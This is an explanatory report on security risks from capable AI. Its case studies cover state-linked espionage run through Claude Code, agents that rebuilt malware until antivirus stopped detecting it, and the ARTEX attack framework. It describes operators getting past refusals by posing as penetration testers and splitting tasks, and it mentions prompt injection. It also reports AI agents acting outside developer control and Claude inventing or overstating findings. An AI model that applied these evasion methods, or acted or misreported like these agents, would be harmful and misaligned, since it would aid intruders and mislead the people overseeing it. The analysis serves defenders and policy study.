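# Misuse and security risks of highly capable AI systems

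## How a capable AI system can end up doing harm

Highly capable AI systems can do harm when hostile people use them, when someone steals or copies them, or when they act outside their developers' control. The harms include fraud, computer break-ins, covert propaganda, surveillance and help with biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which reviewed research published before December 2025, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations. It could not establish whether AI had made cyberattacks more numerous or more severe overall, partly because a rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection.

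### Models, weights, keys and agents

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a written question, and produces an output, such as an answer, a picture or a piece of code. Programmers set up a network of simple processing units and feed it enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. The learned strengths are numbers called the model's weights, and they take the place of rules written by hand. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the weights are ordinary computer files that can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and large enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

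Most people never handle weights and instead use a website or an app to reach a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. Programs reach hosted models through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for sending requests from one piece of software to another. The customer's program attaches an API key to each request. This is a secret code that lets the program in and bills the key's owner, so anyone who learns it can spend the owner's money. Every request still passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can read, record or block it, or close the account behind it.

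An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. Publishing the weights still has benefits. Researchers can examine the model, small firms can build on work they could never have paid for, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models are also widely used. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in which open models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025.

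An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carries out many steps towards a goal. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software performs it, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts older AI applications, which respond to one instruction at a time, with agents, which can plan and adapt over a long sequence of actions with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, an agent's bad command can take effect without a person acting on it, because the software runs it.

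### Four routes to harm

The simplest route is for a hostile person to open an ordinary account with a provider, as in the espionage carried out with Anthropic's model Claude in 2025. The provider has the most control over this route. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers (separate models that flag or block harmful requests or answers), and ban users whose conversations show suspicious patterns. Each of these measures can fail. Users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and they can split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. A banned user may come back under another name. Providers can guard against that by checking identities, or by restricted release, which means giving a model only to vetted users rather than to the public.

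Attackers can also use stolen or resold access. Their requests still go to the provider, so refusals and classifiers still work, but the provider doesn't know who is using the account or API key. Its identity checks covered only the real owner, and a ban falls on that owner, who may already be facing a bill for the attacker's use. Cancelling leaked keys, capping what a key can spend and watching for sudden changes in the volume or kind of requests are more useful here than another check at sign-up.

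A hostile person may also obtain a copy of the model by downloading weights that a developer released openly, stealing weights that a developer meant to keep, or making a partial copy by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of its abilities. The provider then has no account to ban and cannot recall the files, and further training on harmful examples can remove the model's refusals. Developers therefore have to put safeguards in place earlier. They can protect weights against theft, test a model before publishing it, release it in stages to growing groups of users, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which leaving out such material prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Once the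 weights are out, websites that host them can take copies down, which hinders casual users more than determined ones. Other defences have to protect the target, for example through software repairs or checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Security researchers have identified experimental malware that contacts a hosted AI service while running and uses it to generate code that evades antivirus software. The provider can disrupt this malware by suspending the attacker's account. Malware that carried its own model could not be disrupted this way, but at the end of 2025 Bengio and colleagues judged capable models too large to embed in malware.

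An AI system can also do harm without any hostile person involved. It can act outside control because the goal it acquired in training differs from the one its developers intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent with more powerful tools can do more damage through the same kind of error. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, discuss a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Account checks don't help when the developer is operating the system. A sandbox (an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems) can help, as can narrow permissions, monitoring, human approval of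 risky steps and a dependable way to stop the system.

People call this last route "loss of control", a phrase they use in two senses. In the broad sense, a system takes consequential actions that its developer or operator did not intend and does not stop in time. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for the far more severe case in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. They judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities. A break-in that a developer can end by switching off its agents is loss of control only in the broad sense.

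Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person intends the harm, but the two can overlap. Someone might deliberately instruct a system to escape supervision. An outsider might also plant instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, and so make a well-meaning user's agent do harm. This technique is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require an account, an access key or the model's weights. The most important safeguards against it are the same as those for an agent that goes wrong by itself, especially limits on what the agent can access or change.

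### Uplift

The relevant measure of AI's contribution to an attack is uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than with the other means available. An attacker may use AI and get no uplift from it. Uplift can come from more attempts, a higher chance of success or greater damage per success, and the three multiply. The table below uses invented numbers to show this for a gang that sends fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients.

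| Invented case | Messages a month | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| More attempts | 10,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Higher chance of success | 1,000 | 3% | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Greater damage | 1,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| All three together | 10,000 | 3% | $10,000 | $3,000,000 |

No single change in the table multiplies the loss by more than ten, but together they multiply it by 150. The uplift also depends on the baseline. If the gang could already have sent 8,000 messages using ordinary mailing software and bought templates, the expected loss without the model would have been $160,000. A model that raises the number to 10,000 would then add $40,000 to the expected loss, rather than the $180,000 measured from the first row.

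People disagree about which baseline to use when judging the risk of open-weight models. One proposal is to judge each release by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions can accumulate. If, hypothetically, each of ten releases raised expected damage by 10% over the one before, expected damage would end up at about 2.6 times its starting level.

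Uplift also varies with the person. The same model may save an expert a few hours and help a beginner past an obstacle that would have ended the attempt, and researchers disagree about which effect matters more for biological and chemical weapons. Uplift studies try to measure uplift by comparing people who attempt a task with access to AI to people who attempt it with, say, only the internet. When the real task would be illegal or dangerous, researchers substitute a harmless one that requires similar skills, but it is then uncertain how well the results apply to the real task.

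Liu and colleagues use "uplift" more narrowly, for cases in which AI helps a human attacker, and "autonomy" for cases in which the AI system carries out the whole attack. On the wider definition, autonomy is also a source of uplift, and potentially a large one, because the number of attempts no longer depends on how many skilled people the attacker can employ.

A cyberattack usually has several stages. The attackers gather information about possible targets (reconnaissance) and look for a weakness in one of them. They prepare tools to exploit the weakness, break in, and set up lasting access. Then they pursue their goal, such as stealing data or destroying systems. AI can help at several of these stages, and it helps most where the attackers would otherwise get stuck.

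### Purpose and authority

Concern about misuse predates the current generation of models. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 26 authors from universities, research groups and companies including OpenAI, looked about five years ahead and expected AI to change threats in three ways. It would expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, introduce new ones, and make the typical attack more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. Their main example was the tailored fraudulent message. Attackers had always had to choose between sending a few carefully researched messages and many crude ones, and automation would weaken that trade-off. The report covered digital security, physical security (drones and other robots) and political security (surveillance and propaganda), but not unintended harms. It urged researchers to let the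 possibility of misuse influence what they worked on. Risk teams at the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI assistance as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) explains why nobody can solve the problem of misuse by building only harmless AI. It describes AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", meaning that it can serve defence or research as well as attack. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to get in. A safeguard that blocks every question about such flaws therefore hampers defenders too, and may hamper mainly them if attackers can use an open-weight model instead.

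Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last being those that come from widespread adoption, such as effects on jobs. Under malicious use they list four kinds:

- AI-generated content and criminal activity, including scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks

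The scheme places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Because it classifies harms by cause and type, a single category can include harms from all four routes. A cyberattack, for example, can come from a paying customer, a stolen key, a downloaded model or an agent that nobody told to attack. The survey covers the theft of weights elsewhere, in its discussion of open-weight models. Surveillance, which Brundage and colleagues placed under political security, has no heading of its own.

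Talk of AI "in the wrong hands" is also hardest to apply to surveillance. Deciding whose hands are wrong means judging a user's purpose and authority, not what type of person they are. A security tester and a burglar may give an agent the same commands against the same company, but the company hired only the tester. With states, even legal authority does not settle the matter. An intelligence service may have full authority under its own law to break into a foreign ministry, and the ministry will still regard it as an attacker. A police force that uses AI to track dissidents may be breaking no domestic law. Brundage and colleagues judged harm from the victim's point of view and counted as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Their definition covers governments, and authoritarian ones were among their main worries. It is also very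 broad, since an army defending its country intends to compromise somebody's security too. A provider that checks its customers can find out who they are and sometimes what the law allows them to do, but it cannot establish this way whether a government's purpose is legitimate, because that is a political question.

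## Espionage carried out with Claude, 2025 to 2026

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Its investigators spent the next ten days tracing an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. They banned accounts as they found them and alerted the authorities and some of the targets. Anthropic published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November. It calls the attackers GTG-1002, after "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it has observed abusing AI. In a shorter article with the same title, Anthropic said it had high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

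### How GTG-1002 divided the work

The operators built an attack framework, software that lets AI agents carry out the stages of a cyberattack. An operator entered a target, and one instance of Claude broke the job into small technical tasks and passed them to other instances. Those instances ran ordinary open-source security programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. The framework kept a record of each intrusion so that work could resume where it had stopped.

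Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got past the refusals by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Splitting up the attack also helped, because no single instance of Claude received the whole plan. The deception lasted long enough for the campaign to start, but the persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

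The table follows the stages in Anthropic's account.

| Stage | Work done by Claude | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and listed the systems on them | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
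| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of the credentials and access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Wrote up the whole operation as it went along | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

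In one example Anthropic gave, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to break in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions.

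Anthropic concluded from the pace and volume of the activity that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second, but corrected this the next day. The company did not define a unit of tactical work. Measured by time alone, Claude's share in the two examples would be between 86% and 99%.

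The percentage covers running the attacks but not preparing for them, however the work is counted. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. That is an estimate of labour saved, and is little evidence of whether the attackers could have done without expertise.

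Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded, and said that the attackers had reached major technology companies and government agencies, which it did not name. The attackers also targeted financial institutions and chemical manufacturers.

Throughout the operation, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic described as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors also make the 80 to 90% figure harder to interpret, because a measure based on activity includes the time Claude spent on false leads.

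### What outside researchers doubted

The first complaints were about evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research groups. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were.

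The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity had also concluded that a suspected Chinese group was using language models, and it supplied indicators that others could check. The Stack quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. A commercial motive would be a good reason to want evidence that others can examine, though it would not mean the attack was fictitious.

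The American non-profit MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of attackers' methods. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, bases its list of techniques on Anthropic's own report, so it is not independent confirmation. MITRE is slightly more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, describing a "likely China nexus" actor.

A separate objection was that the attackers had gained little from using Claude. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) pointed out that they had used familiar tools that defenders already knew how to detect, and that most of their attempts had failed. Ars Technica asked whether more traditional methods would have broken into more organisations. Nobody can answer that from Anthropic's account, because it contains no comparable campaign without AI. Klein estimated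 that Claude mainly increased the number of attacks a few people could run at once. There is no evidence that it made an attack on any given target more likely to succeed.

Several researchers also doubted the degree of autonomy. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get a model to do what everyone else found difficult. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model", with AI coordinating the work under human direction. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, found the coordination alarming, though he thought the individual attacks were trivial. Anthropic's Klein also said the operation was not fully automatic, so these positions are closer to the company's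 than the headlines suggested.

Other people's retellings made the attack sound more autonomous than Anthropic had described. At a US House of Representatives hearing on 17 December 2025, subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said the case had shown that complex attacks could proceed with "little to no human interaction". By Anthropic's account, a person approved each move from reconnaissance to break-in. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, Logan Graham of Anthropic also had to explain to the subcommittees that nobody had hacked the company itself, and that the attackers had used Claude as customers.

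The evidence for blaming China is partly circumstantial. Klein said that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that their targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and suggested that the attackers wanted publicity. Claude may simply have been the best tool available to them. Other suspected spies kept using it after the November disclosure, which suggests that they thought its help was worth the risk of discovery.

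Later evidence has answered some of these doubts. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a marked improvement in models released from about November 2025. One experimental attack agent, cochise, succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with the newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In July 2026 researchers documented JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that a language model carried out in full. The claim that agents cannot link the stages of an attack is no longer plausible. But these results came from later systems, and the estimate of what Claude did in September 2025 still rests on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

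### Malware that agents rebuilt

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups. The report's most extensive espionage case is GTG-20006, a group with at least one Russian-speaking operator, who used the name "JackPoterz". Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage.

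GTG-20006 used agents to weaken one of the main defences against malware. When a security company discovers a malicious program, it writes a signature, a description that lets its products recognise further copies. The attackers then have to alter the program or write a new one, which has traditionally cost them time and skilled labour. GTG-20006 automated this work in a loop:

1. Agents monitored whether security products detected any of the group's malware.
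2. When a product did, agents identified the part that had given the program away, changed it and rebuilt the program.
3. They continued making changes until the products no longer detected it.
4. The new version went onto disposable servers, ready for use against victims.

People mainly stepped in to refine the written instructions that guided the agents. Anthropic argues that the loop shifts the burden back to defenders, because capable attackers could, "at least in theory", get past new signatures faster than security companies can produce them. Anthropic gave no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded. The loop is most useful against defences that look for known programs. A rebuilt program still has to steal passwords and send them somewhere, and defenders can look for that behaviour instead.

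Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. The count includes organisations that the group attacked, those it had only examined from outside, and those that appeared in its plans. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which makes it sound as though the group broke into all of them.

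Where the group did get in, it took a great deal:

- It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design, parts and suppliers.
- It took email records from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
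- It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on more than half a million companies.
- It took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

The group also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it could offer them malware. It could identify people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers, by combining what it learned from the devices with guest records stolen from hotel systems.

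Microsoft (2026) had already described the hotel operation on 31 July, based on what it saw on the victims' side. It attributed the campaign to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft reported that the attackers used AI to support a significant portion of these operations. Its analysis of the malware also fits Anthropic's account of the loop. The attackers were rapidly revising their main spying program. Comments in another program named Microsoft's detection signatures and explained how the code avoided them, and their style suggested that AI might have helped write the code.

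The hotel campaign is much better supported than GTG-1002 ever was, because Microsoft could observe infected networks and examine the malware directly. Microsoft did not investigate alone, however, and thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. It confirmed that the campaign existed, that AI played a large part in it, and who was probably behind it, but it did not measure how much the agents had done without people.

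According to Anthropic, the group automated some tasks more than others. A person chose each target, while scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and emptied victims' cloud storage with nobody involved.

### A continuous search for software flaws

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates in the school of computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic said only that two of the operators were students, although press coverage attributed the whole operation to two undergraduates.

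The group used Claude to look for zero-days, software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Attackers value them because no fix exists yet. Agents took apart the software of network and security appliances, identified possible vulnerabilities, and wrote code to exploit the suspected flaws. They tested the code on copies of the product in the group's own laboratory and revised it until it worked. The group added the finished exploits to a private collection. The agents recorded what they had learned and continued the search while the group's members were away.

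One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic did not report how many were real, and models tend to overstate their findings. A separate effort against a major intrusion detection product has firmer results, because the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory. The group also produced working exploits for several appliance families and tried to use exploits against government organisations' appliances in various countries.

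Other agents scanned the internet for exposed systems, and each round of results added targets for the next. Thirteen more ran on a schedule and collected published material, including documents from American military and government websites. Reading public documents is a normal part of intelligence work, usually done by analysts, and does not involve breaking into systems.

The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in sectors including education, energy, finance and government. Anthropic described three successful intrusions, in which the group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

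The published evidence does not show whom the group was working for. Anthropic called the operation espionage and said that the collected material matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it did not name a sponsor. The operators did hands-on break-in work only against victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. Students hoping to enter the security industry might also collect exploits to sell or to show an employer, whether or not they also work for a state.

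### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of how attackers use AI than the individual cases can. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein, who all work for Anthropic, selected accounts with enough detail about the activity to match it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, rather than taking a random sample. They recorded 13,873 instances of these techniques.

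Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. According to Anthropic's summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from a compromised computer to others on the same network. GTG-1002 was therefore highly unusual among Claude's abusers. Over the year, though, activity shifted somewhat from getting into networks to working inside them. Attempts to find valid accounts within a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

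Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of separate ratings for the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Because the ratings are added rather than multiplied, an account can score well above zero even if no victim is known. Defenders can use the score to decide which cases deserve attention, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise to 56% does not measure a rise in damage.

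Better detection may also explain part of the increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If Anthropic became better at recognising serious operations, a larger share of its bans would fall on serious operators even if attackers had not changed. The requirement for detailed records could have a similar effect, since long and elaborate operations leave more to analyse. Guru and colleagues reasonably treat the shift towards work inside networks as a sign that behaviour really changed, but the shift comes from the same accounts and is subject to the same selection.

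Attackers with little skill could evidently attempt much the same range of things with Claude as experts could. The least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in that score.

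However, the study looked at what attackers attempted, and did not compare how often skilled and unskilled attackers broke in. Anthropic also had to judge people's skill from their activity, and errors there would weaken any correlation. The most careful experts may be missing from the study because they were never caught.

### Whether attackers still need skill

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argued that individuals could now sustain campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier, and that investigators could no longer infer from an operation's sophistication that a state was behind it.

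The espionage cases support the claim about numbers better than the claim about skill, because none of the groups resembles a beginner who achieved a successful intrusion just by asking Claude for one. By Anthropic's account, GTG-1002 was a well-resourced, professional group that had to build a complicated framework before Claude could do anything for it. GTG-20006 appears to belong to one of the most experienced espionage organisations in the world. The students in GTG-10007 were young, but at least one had worked in the security industry and was a candidate for a professional hacking job.

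Anthropic has stronger examples outside espionage. GTG-50029, a lone political activist using stolen API keys, broke into at least 14 organisations. The report does not establish how much the activist already knew, but one person did work that would once have taken several. The need for skill may also be falling because many less skilled attackers can use software that one expert has written. Klein said building the framework was the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation, and several later groups downloaded a public one.

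The claim in Anthropic's heading has a good deal of support if "sophisticated" means large, fast and well organised. The support is weak if the word means using methods that defenders have never seen, because Anthropic also said that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Most relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated systems. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that AI has greatly reduced the labour an attack requires.

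Even that conclusion depends on cases that Anthropic selected. The company described them as the most notable and novel activity it had found, not as typical misuse. Striking successes cannot show how many people asked Claude for help without success. Measuring the effect on beginners would take an uplift study.

A provider also sees only part of an attack. It has the requests and the model's answers, more than most investigators ever get, but may have to rely on victims or other companies to learn what happened outside its own systems. This matters particularly when the model's answers describe successes that did not occur. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways its investigators find suspicious activity, and Microsoft's work on GTG-20006 shows how much another company's investigation can add.

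Providers have reasons both to play down serious misuse of their products and to exaggerate it. Reporting a case is embarrassing and invites questions about why the safeguards failed, but it also advertises the product's power and the provider's vigilance. These incentives do not make the reported facts wrong, though they do make a provider a poor sole judge of how important its own cases are.

Combining several providers' reports helps with some of this. Happe and colleagues examined reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up existing work and rarely to carry out novel attacks. They also concluded that the skill needed to use or develop attack tools had dropped sharply. These reports still don't cover attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. Free attack frameworks such as ARTEX, which works with any model, make it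 easier to carry out attacks this way.

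## ARTEX: free attack software that works with any model

In 2025, GTG-1002 had to build an attack framework before Claude could do much for it. Less than a year later, anyone could download ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. It works with almost any language model, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several Chinese ones. Its developer released it for security testing in July 2026, and by August attackers were using it against organisations around the world.

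### Release and takedown

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, probably in July. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, gives that month. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August, possibly because the FBI dates the first known attacks to then. Martin (2026), writing six days later for the same news site in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, gives July. The FBI estimated that the project gained 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within ten weeks. The developer took it down on 8 October, exactly ten weeks after 30 July, which also fits a July release.

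Press reports have identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said ARTEX was meant for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation has specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses it can then fix. In a statement on 8 October, the developer said that malicious people had abused the tool, and denied any responsibility for their crimes.

The takedown came too late to stop ARTEX from spreading. Anyone who had downloaded it could still run it and publish it again. The FBI found that it was still available through copies on code-sharing sites, adapted versions, archives and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

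By early November the security company Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles that anyone could reach over the internet. A console is the page from which a user controls the program. The figure doesn't show how many attackers use ARTEX, because some consoles may belong to researchers studying it or to security testers using it as its developer intended, and one attacker can run several. The total number of installations is probably far higher, because the scan misses consoles behind firewalls or on private networks.

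### From a sentence to an attack

An ARTEX user describes a goal in ordinary language, such as getting into a company's customer records. The program uses a language model to turn the goal into commands, which specialised agents carry out. One agent might list the company's systems visible from the internet while another looks for weaknesses in those already found. According to the FBI, the user has little to do after setting the goal.

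A simple automated scanner runs through a fixed list of checks, whereas ARTEX's agents react to what they find. An agent can alter a failed attempt and try again within seconds, or take a password it has found and try it elsewhere. A second FBI notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists both behaviours among the signs that an intruder is an AI agent.

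ARTEX does not include a model and connects to one through an API. Most models have similar APIs, so switching models takes little more than a new address and API key. The tools and the instructions for the agents stay in ARTEX. An attacker banned by one provider can therefore switch to another provider's model. An attacker can also improve an old copy of ARTEX by connecting it to a newer model, without further work by the developer.

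Chinese models were the most common on installations that attackers controlled, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI explained that these models are reasonably capable and fairly cheap, and have no noticeable safeguards against attacks that the user describes as penetration testing. GTG-1002 used the same pretext on Claude. Price matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an attack on many targets can require a huge number of requests. Amazon reported in November that some groups avoid paying by running ARTEX on stolen API keys. The FBI's finding covers only installations that investigators could examine and link to attackers, so it may miss more careful groups that prefer other models.

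### What the FBI reported

Both FBI notices call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, explains that American agencies now use this term for AI in general. The term does not mean the software is cleverer than people.

The most widely quoted finding from 13 November was that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (the control an administrator has) in under three hours. These were some of the faster cases, and even they were not obviously faster than GTG-1002's work with Claude.

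Even so, three hours gives defenders very little time. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic and is likely to set off alarms, but a security team that reads its alerts the next morning may find the data already gone. The FBI also found that ARTEX was particularly good at exploiting systems, such as supplier portals and outdated services, that get less attention than a company's main applications.

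Getting into one system did not guarantee control of the rest. In activity the FBI catalogued, AI agents listed more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and computers, and looked for machines without a particular security product. When the agents tried to move to the servers that control access to the whole network, security software on the machines blocked them.

The FBI said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. One of its two main examples is the compromise of a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. This is poor evidence for the claim, because Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, who are unlikely to be beginners. The scale of the attack is also uncertain. The alert of 13 November described access to more than 2,250 downstream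 customers' systems. In the text that Salina Post, a local news site in Kansas, reprinted as *FBI warning* (2026) on 19 November, the same sentence mentions only attempted sign-ins, many of which may have failed.

The notice of 5 December extended the warning from ARTEX to automated attacks in general. The FBI said that attackers had been using AI frameworks against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It recommended that organisations automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected computers, and have staff review the action afterwards. It also advised replacing permanent passwords for machines with short-lived ones that give access only to what a task requires, so that an agent that finds one can do less with it.

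### The attacks on the European Commission and on banks

The European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed on 19 November that it had suffered an attack. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the first signs had appeared on 22 October and called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign". He did not name the tool or suggest a motive. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution and notified the people affected. Regnier said investigators did not know of any ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, which leaves open a smaller breach. The investigation was still under way.

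The link to ARTEX comes from Politico, which broke the story and reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, had found that the attackers used it. Martin also cites reports that the Commission's personnel systems were out of order for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services. The Commission may have caused some of this disruption itself by taking services offline, so the length of the outage is a poor measure of how far the attackers got. If Politico is right about the tool, the Commission detected the attack two weeks after ARTEX had disappeared from its original page.

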